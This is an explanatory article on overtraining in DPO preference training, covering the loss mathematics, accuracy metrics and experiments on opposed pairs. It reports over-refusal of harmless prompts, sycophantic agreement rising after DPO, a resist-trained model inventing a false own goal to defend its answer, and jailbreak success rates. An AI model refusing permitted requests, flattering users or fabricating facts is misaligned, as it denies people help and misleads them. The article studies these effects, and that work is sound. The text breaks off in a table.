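# Overtraining in preference optimisation: how pushing some preference pairs further can cost performance on opposed pairs

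## Preference pairs, the training loss and what overtraining means

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text and usually fine-tune it on example answers. They then give it pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and adjust the model to make answers like that one more probable and answers like the other less probable. This stage suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than they can describe, such as a helpful tone or good judgement about which requests to refuse.

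Overtraining, roughly, is preference training that runs too long or pushes too hard. The model can keep widening the gap on pairs it already orders correctly while pairs that call for the opposite behaviour become wrongly ordered, or while the answers it generates get worse. A more precise definition requires the loss function, because several of the numbers that developers watch during training look alike but measure different things.

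Much of the evidence concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trained a separate reward model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give higher-scoring answers. DPO drops both steps and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

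### Where the pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used training library, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". In real pairs, both answers may run to several hundred words, and the rejected one may be adequate.

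In the original scheme, human raters decide which answer in a pair is better, but how much they agreed is often lost. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, noted that the vast majority of datasets at the time either relied on a single rater or released only the aggregated verdict. With only the verdict, a pair on which raters split six to four looks the same in training as a unanimous one.

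Many developers now use another model to judge answers. The Japanese group LLM-jp sampled four answers to each prompt, had an AI judge score most of them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and paired the best with the worst (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). It kept these pairs only if the best answer scored above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, and it discarded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This left roughly 150,000 pairs for each of two model sizes. At the video platform Bilibili, Li, Zhang and colleagues used an in-house reward model for writing tasks and manual annotation for pairs about following instructions (*Index SLM Technical Report*, 2026).

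Preference pairs can also be made without judging the answers. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI took chosen answers from a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected answers from a much weaker one, Qwen 3 0.6B, and relied on the models' difference in ability to create the contrast between the answers in each pair.

All of these sources introduce biases. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that human approval tends to track surface features such as an authoritative tone, and that AI judges pass on their own blind spots. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed more than twice as much sycophantic agreement with users after its DPO stage as before it. Training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone produced more of this agreement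 than training on AI-judged pairs alone. Training on a pair teaches the model whatever differences separate the two answers, some of which the pair's creator may not have intended.

### From a label to a loss

DPO starts from a standard model of choice. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

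P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a reward lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%.

RLHF estimates r and then looks for the language model π that maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL divergence measures how far the new model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over answers y sampled from the new model, π. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as π favours answers that were improbable under π₀. The setting β controls how strongly training penalises that movement.

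This problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) only rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1, but computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The probability of each label can then be written in terms of only the two language models, and training makes the observed labels as likely as possible.

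For a single pair, with y⁺ as the chosen answer and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss comes out as −log σ(βΔ), where

Δ = [log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)] − [log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x)]

The first bracket is the gap in log-probability between the two answers under the model being trained. The second is the same gap under the reference model. Δ, the log-ratio gain, is therefore how much the gap has grown since training began. It is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The log-probability of an answer is normally a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so tiny changes per token can add up to a large gain in a long answer. For example, 0.05 nats per token over 400 tokens is 20 nats.

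The loss pushes up the margin, which is β times Δ. Li and colleagues trained with β = 0.1 for one pass over the data, while the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* gives β = 0.5 and two passes. A margin of 2 requires a gain of 20 nats in Δ at β = 0.1 but only 4 nats at β = 0.5. In theory, a large β is therefore the cautious setting, because the model reaches the same margin with less movement. Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that a small β leaves a model free to over-optimise. Hugging Face's description of β as the strength of the preference signal can be confusing, because it makes a large value sound aggressive.

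To see how hard a given pair pulls on the model, look at the gradient. A training step moves the model's weights in the direction

β · σ(−margin) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

The term in brackets is the direction that raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's gradient weight, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the margin grows.

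| Margin | Probability the model assigns to the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

Every pair starts at margin 0, because π and π₀ are the same model before the first step. By margin 5, a pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to about 1/75 of its starting value, though it never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

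The original objective penalises KL divergence over answers that the model generates. The DPO loss contains only the log-probabilities of two stored answers, so it does not measure what happens to the model's other possible answers. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

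### Reward accuracy, ranking accuracy and win rate

The margin measures change from the reference model, so it can be positive even when the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by 10 nats, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the chosen one. Training then shifts the difference by 4 nats towards the chosen answer. The margin is now positive, so the pair counts as a success under reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. But the model still favours the rejected answer by 6 nats, a factor of roughly 400, so the pair counts as a failure under ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

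Chen and colleagues calculated that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). Take c = 10. With β = 0.1, a gain of 4 nats lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.513, and the order flips at 0.313. With β = 0.5, the same gain lowers the loss to 0.127, which suggests that the pair is almost learned, but the order flips only at 0.0067, when the gradient weight is close to zero.

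Real training runs largely match this arithmetic. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered training pairs by the point of lowest validation loss (the loss on pairs held out of training). Finished models also rank pairs poorly. Zephyr 7B, which its developers trained with DPO, ordered only 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for answer length. These scores don't mean that Zephyr is a bad chat model. A longer answer has a lower total probability simply because it is longer, and Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study training, not to grade models.

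The two accuracies are easy to mix up in training logs. Hugging Face's library logs reward accuracy as "rewards/accuracies". Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to another training service, lists a metric called "accuracy" beside the margin and describes it as how often the model prefers the chosen response. That description fits ranking accuracy better. Someone who takes a reward accuracy of 90% to mean that the model favours the better answer nine times out of ten may be badly wrong.

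Both accuracies are computed on stored answers, whereas win rate is measured on answers the model generates. A judge compares each generated answer with a competing answer to the same prompt, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Human judges are the gold standard but expensive, so many studies use an AI judge and accept its biases.

In the Pythia run that Chen and colleagues followed, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but as the model moved further from the reference model, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate under DPO. They also saw win rates peak and then decline as training moved models away from the reference.

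### Overtraining and opposed pairs

Overtraining is preference optimisation carried past the point where fitting the training pairs more closely lowers performance on other pairs or on generated answers. A poor result on some group of pairs at the end of a run counts as overtraining only if an earlier checkpoint, or a gentler run on the same data, did better. Overtraining is not quite the same as textbook overfitting, in which the loss on held-out pairs starts to rise. In the Pythia run, the win rate was already falling while the held-out loss was still improving.

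The idea comes from work on over-optimising reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised against the smaller models, the large model's score first rose and then fell. "Overtraining" has a different meaning in pretraining, where Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, use "catastrophic overtraining" for pretraining that goes on so long that later fine-tuning works less well.

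Two other problems are often called overtraining. One-sided data can degrade a behaviour from the first training step, before any overtraining has happened. Likelihood displacement can occur while a run's win rate is still rising. Either may accompany overtraining, but the remedies differ, so it is useful to identify which problem an experiment has shown.

An average score over all pairs can hide which pairs have improved or worsened. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference objective after another. Depending on the objectives, their order and the strength of their signals, later training partly reversed the effects of earlier training, left them unchanged, strengthened them, or redistributed gains and losses among individual pairs.

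Saying that training harms "the other side" is ambiguous. It can refer to the rejected answer within a pair, which training is meant to make less likely relative to the chosen one. It can also refer to a different prompt whose right answer calls for the opposite behaviour, and worse performance there is real damage. Opposed pairs are two groups of pairs whose prompts call for opposite behaviours in this way.

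Refusals are a common example of opposed pairs. A model should decline to help someone poison a neighbour's dog, but it should help someone who asks which foods are poisonous to dogs. A refusal is therefore the chosen answer in a pair built on the harmful request and the rejected answer in a pair built on the harmless one. If a model is trained only on the harmful requests, the training data contains no pair in which a refusal is the rejected answer.

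In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 open models refused harmless prompts and how often they answered harmful ones unsafely. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts, including a request for help with a website for debatable content and free speech, and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of the harmful ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the rates were 0.26% and 29.71%. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates under 1%, while Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%). Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was about −0.03. So although opposed pairs call for opposite behaviour, a model doesn't necessarily have to trade one off against the other. The audit compares finished models, so it doesn't show what any particular stage of training did.

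Li and colleagues tried two ways of building refusal pairs for Bilibili's 1.9-billion-parameter model. When people wrote the refusals used as chosen answers, the model's refusal rate became inflated and it forgot other things it had learned. When the model wrote the refusals itself, under a system prompt that induced it to refuse, they saw neither effect. Their explanation is that the human-written refusals were improbable text for the model, so training had to force it towards them. They publish no figures for this comparison.

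## What happens to the opposite behaviour when training rewards one side

Factual questions are a clearer test of opposed pairs than refusals, because people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. If someone disputes a model's factual answer, the model should keep the answer if it was right and change it if it was wrong, and the answer can be checked against an answer key.

### Holding firm and giving way

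Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, ran this test on three open models: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained one version of each model only to resist persuasion, one only to accept it, and one on an equal mix of both, which they call persuasion-balanced training.

The training pairs came from debates in which Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B argued over trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies under different instructions, such as to resist or accept the other side's argument, and each reply started its own branch of the debate. A reply scored a point for a correct answer, plus all the points scored later in its branch. When two alternatives gave different answers, the higher-scoring one became the chosen reply in a preference pair. An incorrect reply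 could therefore be chosen if it steered the debate towards the right answer. Pairs that reward giving way were scarcer, so the researchers reduced the data for the other two kinds of training to match.

Every model had 240 steps of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies, then five passes of DPO over the data (two for the 70B model). In half of the test cases, the model has answered correctly and is then given an argument for a wrong answer, while in the other half it has answered wrongly and is given an argument for the correct one. The figures below are the percentage of cases that end with the correct answer, shown as the mean ± standard deviation over three runs.

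| Model | Training | Resists false persuasion | Accepts true correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.28 | 65.60 | 45.44 |
| | Accept-only | 20.88 ± 0.86 | 62.57 ± 3.65 | 41.72 ± 1.44 |
| | Resist-only | 64.69 ± 10.18 | 22.40 ± 4.73 | 43.55 ± 7.40 |
| | Balanced | 53.00 ± 1.99 | 59.23 ± 6.29 | 56.11 ± 4.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.11 | 59.23 | 43.17 |
| | Accept-only | 27.64 ± 5.87 | 57.40 ± 10.32 | 42.52 ± 7.54 |
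| | Resist-only | 54.67 ± 6.98 | 19.44 ± 0.73 | 37.05 ± 3.68 |
| | Balanced | 61.73 ± 6.13 | 60.21 ± 0.47 | 60.97 ± 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.52 ± 1.52 | 61.50 ± 1.37 | 58.01 ± 0.17 |
| | Accept-only | 41.69 ± 10.05 | 66.21 ± 6.46 | 53.95 ± 8.00 |
| | Resist-only | 50.72 ± 16.53 | 13.67 ± 6.17 | 32.19 ± 11.31 |
| | Balanced | 80.41 ± 3.36 | 68.72 ± 3.50 | 74.56 ± 2.73 |

Resist-only training doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score on resisting false persuasion, from 27.11 to 54.67, but cut its score on accepting true corrections from 59.23 to 19.44. Mistral-7B changed in much the same way. Balanced training brought the Llama model to 61.73 on resisting false persuasion and 60.21 on accepting true corrections, so it improved resistance more than resist-only training did. The balanced Mistral-7B model resisted false persuasion less well than the resist-only one, but it kept most of its openness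 to correction.

One sample dialogue is about who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The resist-only model first answered that nobody did. When the other model pointed to Martin Peters's goal, the first model replied that this had really been an own goal by the German player Helmut Haller.

Resist-only training did not improve the 70B model even at resisting (50.72, against 54.52 before training), and results varied widely between runs. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that in some runs the model refused to answer questions at all. In a separate test, its accuracy on trivia questions before anyone challenged it fell from 73.10% to 43.87%, with a standard deviation of 27.80 points. The 8B model's accuracy fell from 61.60% to 32.03%, with far less variation.

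A model that always repeated its previous answer would get every false-persuasion case right and every true-correction case wrong, for an overall score of 50%. The resist-only Llama models scored 37.05% and 32.19%, so stubbornness alone can't explain their results. They had lost some of their ability to answer the question, as well as their willingness to change an answer.

The paper presents accept-only training as the reverse case, but the evidence is weaker. Acceptance rose only in the 70B model and fell slightly in the two smaller ones. The smaller models already accepted most arguments, good or bad, so perhaps they had little left to learn from these pairs.

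A test of resistance alone would have missed the damage from resist-only training. On FARM, a benchmark that measures how often an adversary can persuade a model to accept misinformation, the 70B model's rate fell from 60.82% to 15.13% with resist-only training and to 22.69% with balanced training, so the resist-only model did best. In debates with an untrained 8B partner, though, it was the weaker of the two and lowered its partner's performance.

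The 8B version of the balanced model switched answers when the proposed alternative looked more plausible than its original answer. The probabilities it gave to those two answers were enough to predict whether it would switch in about 96% of cases. This makes sense because a model that always resisted or always agreed would fail some of the pairs in a balanced set. A resist-only set does not penalise a general habit of disagreeing, and a later section explains how features shared by many prompts can spread that habit to other prompts.

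### More of the same pairs

These results come from finished models, so they don't show how the harm grows with training. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing this in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* by training on different amounts of one-sided data.

The experiment used 2,246 multiple-choice questions, 1,300 from MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) and 946 from SALAD-Bench (safety), with half kept for testing. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question and was then given three rounds of arguments for a different answer. These supported a plausible wrong option if its first answer was right, and the right option if its first answer was wrong. The arguments came in seven styles, ranging from simple repetition to appeals to evidence, authority or emotion.

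To make preference pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write an ideal reply to each argument, rebutting misleading arguments and conceding to sound ones. They used this as the chosen answer and the model's original reply as the rejected one. A second pair from the same round rewarded picking the correct option afterwards. Of these pairs, the "Resist" dataset includes only those for misleading arguments, while the "Holistic" dataset also includes those for sound ones. Both datasets also include a small set of pairs that reward correct answers before any argument.

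Tan and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each dataset, always for one pass with β = 0.1. In the tables below, "corrections accepted" is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected after three rounds, and "wrong flips" is the share of initially right answers that it abandoned. All columns except the number of pairs are percentages.

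**MMLU-Pro (knowledge)**

| Training | Pairs | Accuracy before arguments | Corrections accepted | Accuracy after sound arguments | Wrong flips | Accuracy after misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.38 | 98.74 | 99.21 | 96.65 | 1.25 |
| Resist 20% | 5,404 | 37.08 | 92.25 | 95.12 | 72.14 | 10.33 |
| Resist 40% | 10,764 | 35.85 | 50.15 | 68.02 | 24.22 | 27.16 |
| Resist 60% | 16,124 | 36.31 | 27.57 | 53.87 | 11.50 | 32.13 |
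| Resist 80% | 21,441 | 36.15 | 21.00 | 49.56 | 9.48 | 32.73 |
| Resist 100% | 25,610 | 36.46 | 14.35 | 45.58 | 6.57 | 34.07 |
| Holistic 20% | 10,234 | 37.08 | 96.54 | 97.82 | 84.29 | 5.82 |
| Holistic 40% | 20,382 | 37.08 | 94.24 | 96.37 | 79.96 | 7.43 |
| Holistic 60% | 30,530 | 37.23 | 91.46 | 94.64 | 74.03 | 9.67 |
| Holistic 80% | 40,635 | 37.23 | 90.97 | 94.33 | 74.50 | 9.49 |
| Holistic 100% | 48,332 | 37.54 | 89.44 | 93.41 | 73.54 | 9.93 |

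**SALAD-Bench (safety)**

| Training | Accuracy before arguments | Corrections accepted | Accuracy after sound arguments | Wrong flips | Accuracy after misleading arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.03 | 71.65 | 92.07 | 94.16 | 4.21 |
| Resist 20% | 84.11 | 64.76 | 94.40 | 13.64 | 72.64 |
| Resist 40% | 88.35 | 10.39 | 89.56 | 1.99 | 86.59 |
| Resist 60% | 88.77 | 3.77 | 89.19 | 1.33 | 87.59 |
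| Resist 80% | 89.62 | 0.87 | 89.71 | 1.01 | 88.71 |
| Resist 100% | 90.04 | 1.22 | 90.16 | 0.67 | 89.44 |
| Holistic 20% | 86.02 | 86.36 | 98.09 | 24.56 | 64.89 |
| Holistic 40% | 87.08 | 80.09 | 97.43 | 18.91 | 70.61 |
| Holistic 60% | 87.50 | 70.22 | 96.28 | 15.50 | 73.94 |
| Holistic 80% | 88.14 | 70.66 | 96.52 | 14.90 | 75.00 |
| Holistic 100% | 88.98 | 70.33 | 96.73 | 13.98 | 76.54 |

On the knowledge questions, the first fifth of the Resist data cut wrong flips by 24.5 points and accepted corrections by only 6.5. The second fifth cut wrong flips by another 47.9 points and accepted corrections by 42.1. After that, accepted corrections fell more than wrong flips did. Going from 40% to 60% of the data cut wrong flips by 12.7 points and accepted corrections by 22.6, and going from 60% to 100% cut wrong flips by 4.9 points and accepted corrections by 13.2.

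On the safety questions, the trade-off worsened sooner. The first fifth of the data cut wrong flips from 94.16% to 13.64%. The second fifth removed most of the rest, but accepted corrections fell from 64.76% to 10.39%. After that, wrong flips could barely fall any further, while accepted corrections still dropped to around 1%.

A model that gives way to everyone accepts every correction and every falsehood, so the difference between the two rates measures judgement better than either column alone. For Resist training on MMLU-Pro, the difference starts at 2 points, rises to 20 and then 26, and falls back to 16, 12 and 8 as the data grows. On SALAD-Bench, it jumps from −23 to 51 and then drops to 8 and roughly zero. A moderate amount of one-sided training therefore taught the model to tell good arguments from bad ones, and further training on the same kind of pair undid most of that. Of the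 experiments on opposed pairs, this one comes closest to measuring a dose effect.

Training on the balanced Holistic set avoids the collapse. The difference ends at 16 points on MMLU-Pro and 56 on SALAD-Bench, close to its best level on both. But the Holistic model still does poorly on knowledge questions, abandoning 73.54% of its correct answers under misleading pressure. The 20% Resist model, trained on about a ninth as many pairs, does slightly better than the full Holistic model on both MMLU-Pro rates and is not far behind on SALAD-Bench. Much of the balanced set's advantage appears only in comparison with overtrained one-sided runs.

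The table doesn't show variation between runs, and some of the safety percentages are based on very few cases. After full Resist training, the model initially got about 47 of the 472 safety test questions wrong. With seven styles of argument for each question, that gives about 329 dialogues, so the 1.22% acceptance rate represents four dialogues. The 0.87% in the row above represents three. A difference of one dialogue is too small to show a real recovery between 80% and 100% of the data.

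There is also a selection effect. Training raised first-answer accuracy on SALAD-Bench from about 72% to 90%, and the questions the model still got wrong may be the ones on which its answers were hardest to change. This can't account for much of the collapse, because the Holistic models had similar first-answer accuracy and accepted at least 70% of corrections, and on MMLU-Pro first-answer accuracy barely changed.

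### Opposite values, and a counterexample

*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies opposed pairs in which neither answer is objectively correct, unlike those in the persuasion experiments. Its Value Conflict Dilemma (VCD) dataset consists of everyday decisions with two to five options, each reflecting one side of a conflict between values, such as risk-taking against caution or competition against collaboration. The prompt specifies which value the user holds, and the model has to pick an option that fits.

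The experiments also used a set of behavioural questions (BQD), where one side calls for made-up facts, short-term thinking or flattery, and the other for accuracy, foresight or honesty. DPO ran for ten passes over roughly 1,000 examples. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy on side A, then side B.

| Questions and model | No training | DPO on A only | DPO on B only | DPO on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
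| VCD, Qwen2.5-3B | 48.30 / 63.51 | 75.44 / 44.79 | 27.50 / 79.66 | 77.75 / 73.94 |
| VCD, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.92 / 74.08 | 65.07 / 69.99 | 35.77 / 77.29 | 72.23 / 74.40 |
| VCD, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.27 / 55.48 | 72.23 / 84.79 | 89.29 / 79.53 | 88.48 / 85.54 |
| BQD, Qwen2.5-3B | 64.00 / 56.00 | 72.67 / 38.00 | 28.00 / 65.33 | 64.00 / 62.00 |
| BQD, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.00 / 57.33 | 84.00 / 42.00 | 58.67 / 68.00 | 75.33 / 66.67 |
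| BQD, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.67 / 58.00 | 96.00 / 42.67 | 56.67 / 72.67 | 95.33 / 92.67 |

Training Qwen2.5-3B on side A of the value conflicts raised its accuracy on that side from 48.30% to 75.44% and lowered its accuracy on side B from 63.51% to 44.79%. Accuracy on the opposite side fell in ten of the twelve one-sided runs, though sometimes only slightly. Models trained on both sides were at least as accurate as the untrained model on each side in every comparison.

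Both exceptions are Llama-3.1-8B runs on VCD, where one-sided DPO improved both sides by at least 24 points. Before training, the model picked a suitable option only about half the time, even though the prompt named the user's value. Training may have taught it to use that instruction, which would help on either side. But Qwen2.5-3B started from a similar level on side A and showed no such benefit, so this can't fully explain the result. Oddly, each Llama run also improved the untrained side more than the trained one. Accidentally swapped column labels would explain that, but not why both sides improved.

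On BQD, the same Llama model behaved like the others. Training on side A lowered side B from 58.00% to 42.67%, and training on side B lowered side A from 84.67% to 56.67%. So whether one-sided training does harm depends on the questions as well as the model.

Training changed free-text answers much less than multiple-choice ones. GPT-4o rated how well Qwen2.5-3B's written answers fitted the stated value, and training on side A lowered the side B score from 8.40 to 7.65 on a ten-point scale. Multiple-choice performance may have fallen more because the training examples were multiple-choice questions.

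Wang and colleagues propose their own remedy, preference-paired fine-tuning, a form of supervised training that uses no rejected answers. For each dilemma, it adds the losses on two answers, one fitting each of the opposing values, and makes a single update from the sum. This avoids the order dependence that comes from alternating between the two sides, where each update starts from weights that the previous one has just changed.

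With this method, Qwen2.5-3B reached 88.29% and 81.84% on the two halves of VCD, compared with 85.06% and 74.20% after ordinary supervised training on the same mix. When the researchers set the weight of one side's loss to zero, the model did badly on that side, but even a small weight brought a large improvement. For Llama-3.1-8B on BQD, the method and ordinary mixed training gave exactly the same scores. Ordinary supervised training on a balanced mix left Qwen2.5-7B less accurate on both halves of VCD than it was before training.

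### Refusals

The evidence on refusals is less clear, partly because few studies measure both sides at more than one point in training. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, used DPO to train three models on 5,406 pairs, each with a safe response chosen and an unsafe one rejected. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose exaggerated caution. Over-refusal rose from 47.6% to 69.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 3.2% to 5.2% in Qwen2.5-14B, but fell from 10.8% to 8.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Safety training therefore does not always increase over-refusal, and the largest rise in percentage points was in the smallest model, which already had the highest rate.

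Guan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on subsets of different sizes, but they tracked only the success rate of a jailbreak prompt that tells the model not to refuse. It fell from 33.9% with 100 pairs to 12.8% with 2,000 and 0.3% with all 5,406. They didn't report over-refusal at the intermediate sizes, so we can't tell whether training on fewer pairs would have kept most of the safety with less over-refusal.

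They then trained the models in the other direction, fine-tuning them after DPO on 20,000 examples of ordinary helpful instruction-following. The 1.5B model's over-refusal rate fell from 69.2% to 32.4%, but the jailbreak's success rate rose from 0.3% to 17.0%.

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a more extreme result from DPO on safety pairs after a supervised stage. With standard ways of sampling and selecting the pairs, safety reached 100% while accuracy on the over-refusal test fell as low as 51.82%. The paper calls this severe overfitting and reports a better balance with its own way of constructing pairs. Because this compares kinds of data, it doesn't establish that shorter training on the standard pairs would have helped.

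Preference training can also make models refuse fewer unsafe prompts. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied DPO with general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on competing answers. After DPO, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts across three safety benchmarks fell by 9.1 percentage points for models whose final stage of pretraining used web text, and by 6.8 points for models whose final stage included safety data. The drop was largest on the unsafe half of XSTest, at 15.5 and 11.7 points respectively.

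Which behaviour weakens depends on which one the pairs reward, and developers can use this. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its 111-billion-parameter model, describes splitting the safety data into prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer, so that the two could be weighted differently. Cohere used supervised training to strengthen refusals and preference pairs to strengthen helpful answers. In this setup, it found that preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal and that its larger models were more prone to overfitting.

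The wording of the chosen refusals matters too. Li and colleagues compared training on human-written refusals with training on self-generated ones. Both reward refusing unsafe requests, but only training on the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate. One-sidedness alone can't explain this difference, which may partly depend on how far training had to move the model.

### Data, training length and the supervised stage

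One-sided training can do harm because the data lacks the other side or because training on it goes on too long, and most of these experiments don't separate the two causes. The persuasion study by Tan and colleagues partly separates them. Its 80% Resist run and 40% Holistic run used about the same number of pairs, which in batches of eight comes to roughly 2,600 updates each. The Resist model accepted 21.00% of valid corrections on MMLU-Pro and the Holistic model accepted 94.24%, so the content of the data made a large difference when training length was about the same.

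Training length also seems to matter, since the 20% and 100% Resist runs used the same kind of pair but had very different results. But each larger subset added new questions as well as more updates. Training five times on the smallest subset would have shown how much of the harm comes from the extra updates alone.

The other studies provide less evidence about overtraining. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave their smaller models five passes of DPO, although these generally converged within two, and they report no intermediate scores. They also chose the final version of each one-sided model using validation examples from that side only, which can favour overtrained checkpoints. Comparing update counts across studies doesn't help much either, because the training settings differ. The 1.5B model in the refusal experiment had only about 42 updates, but with large batches and a learning rate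 fifty times higher than in the Resist runs.

The model could have lost some of its openness to correction before DPO began. Resist-only training in the 2024 experiment started with 240 steps of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen replies, and the paper gives no scores for a model trained only that far.

The value-conflict experiments make this a serious possibility, because Wang and colleagues also ran one-sided supervised training without DPO. On Qwen2.5-3B, supervised training on side A of VCD raised side A from 48.30% to 85.29% and cut side B from 63.51% to 35.32%. The opposite side's score fell in the same ten of twelve cases as under DPO, by an average of about 24 points, compared with 19 under DPO. The two methods ran for different numbers of passes, so these averages don't show that supervised training is more harmful, but the results do show that the pattern can arise without rejected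 answers or a preference loss. The Resist runs are better evidence that DPO can produce the pattern without a separate supervised stage first, since their published training recipe starts from the instruction-tuned model and lists only DPO.

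## Why the loss keeps widening gaps it has already won

In the persuasion experiments, the Resist runs kept making the model less open to correction after it had learned to withstand most false arguments. This is partly because widening the gap between a pair's preferred and rejected responses always lowers the DPO loss, even when the gap is already large.

At large margins, a pair's loss and gradient weight both shrink roughly as e^(−margin) but never reach zero. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide gap therefore still contributes to every update that includes it, and that contribution always pushes toward a wider gap.

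A pair's margin grows much more slowly as it gets larger, but it doesn't stop growing. Suppose a single pair is trained alone at a constant learning rate and only its gradient weight changes. Its margin m then grows at a rate proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), so the training needed to reach m from zero is proportional to m + e^m − 1. In these units, reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4, a margin of 5 takes 152 and a margin of 10 takes about 22,000.

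A real run trains on many pairs, and their weights add up. Eight pairs at margin 2 have a combined weight of 0.95, which is more than the 0.88 of a single pair that has fallen to margin −2. Adam, the optimiser that most developers use, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so if all the gradients shrink together, the steps shrink by less than the weights do.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, point out another reason gaps keep growing. The gradient of log π(y|x) is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, so it doesn't shrink just because the answer becomes improbable. Cutting a rejected answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion hardly changes what the model writes, but it adds 6.9 nats to Δ. Houliston and colleagues warn that this continued fall may raise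 the relative probability of answers outside the pair.

### How rater agreement sets the best margin

When raters disagree and the data records every vote, the loss has a finite minimum. If 80% of raters prefer one answer, the average loss on the pair is −0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m). The majority's votes push the margin up with strength 0.8σ(−m), and the minority's push it down with strength 0.2σ(m). These balance when σ(m) = 0.8, which gives m = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. At β = 0.1, this margin corresponds to Δ = 13.9 nats.

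| Raters who prefer the chosen answer | Best margin | Δ at β = 0.1 (nats) | Δ at β = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
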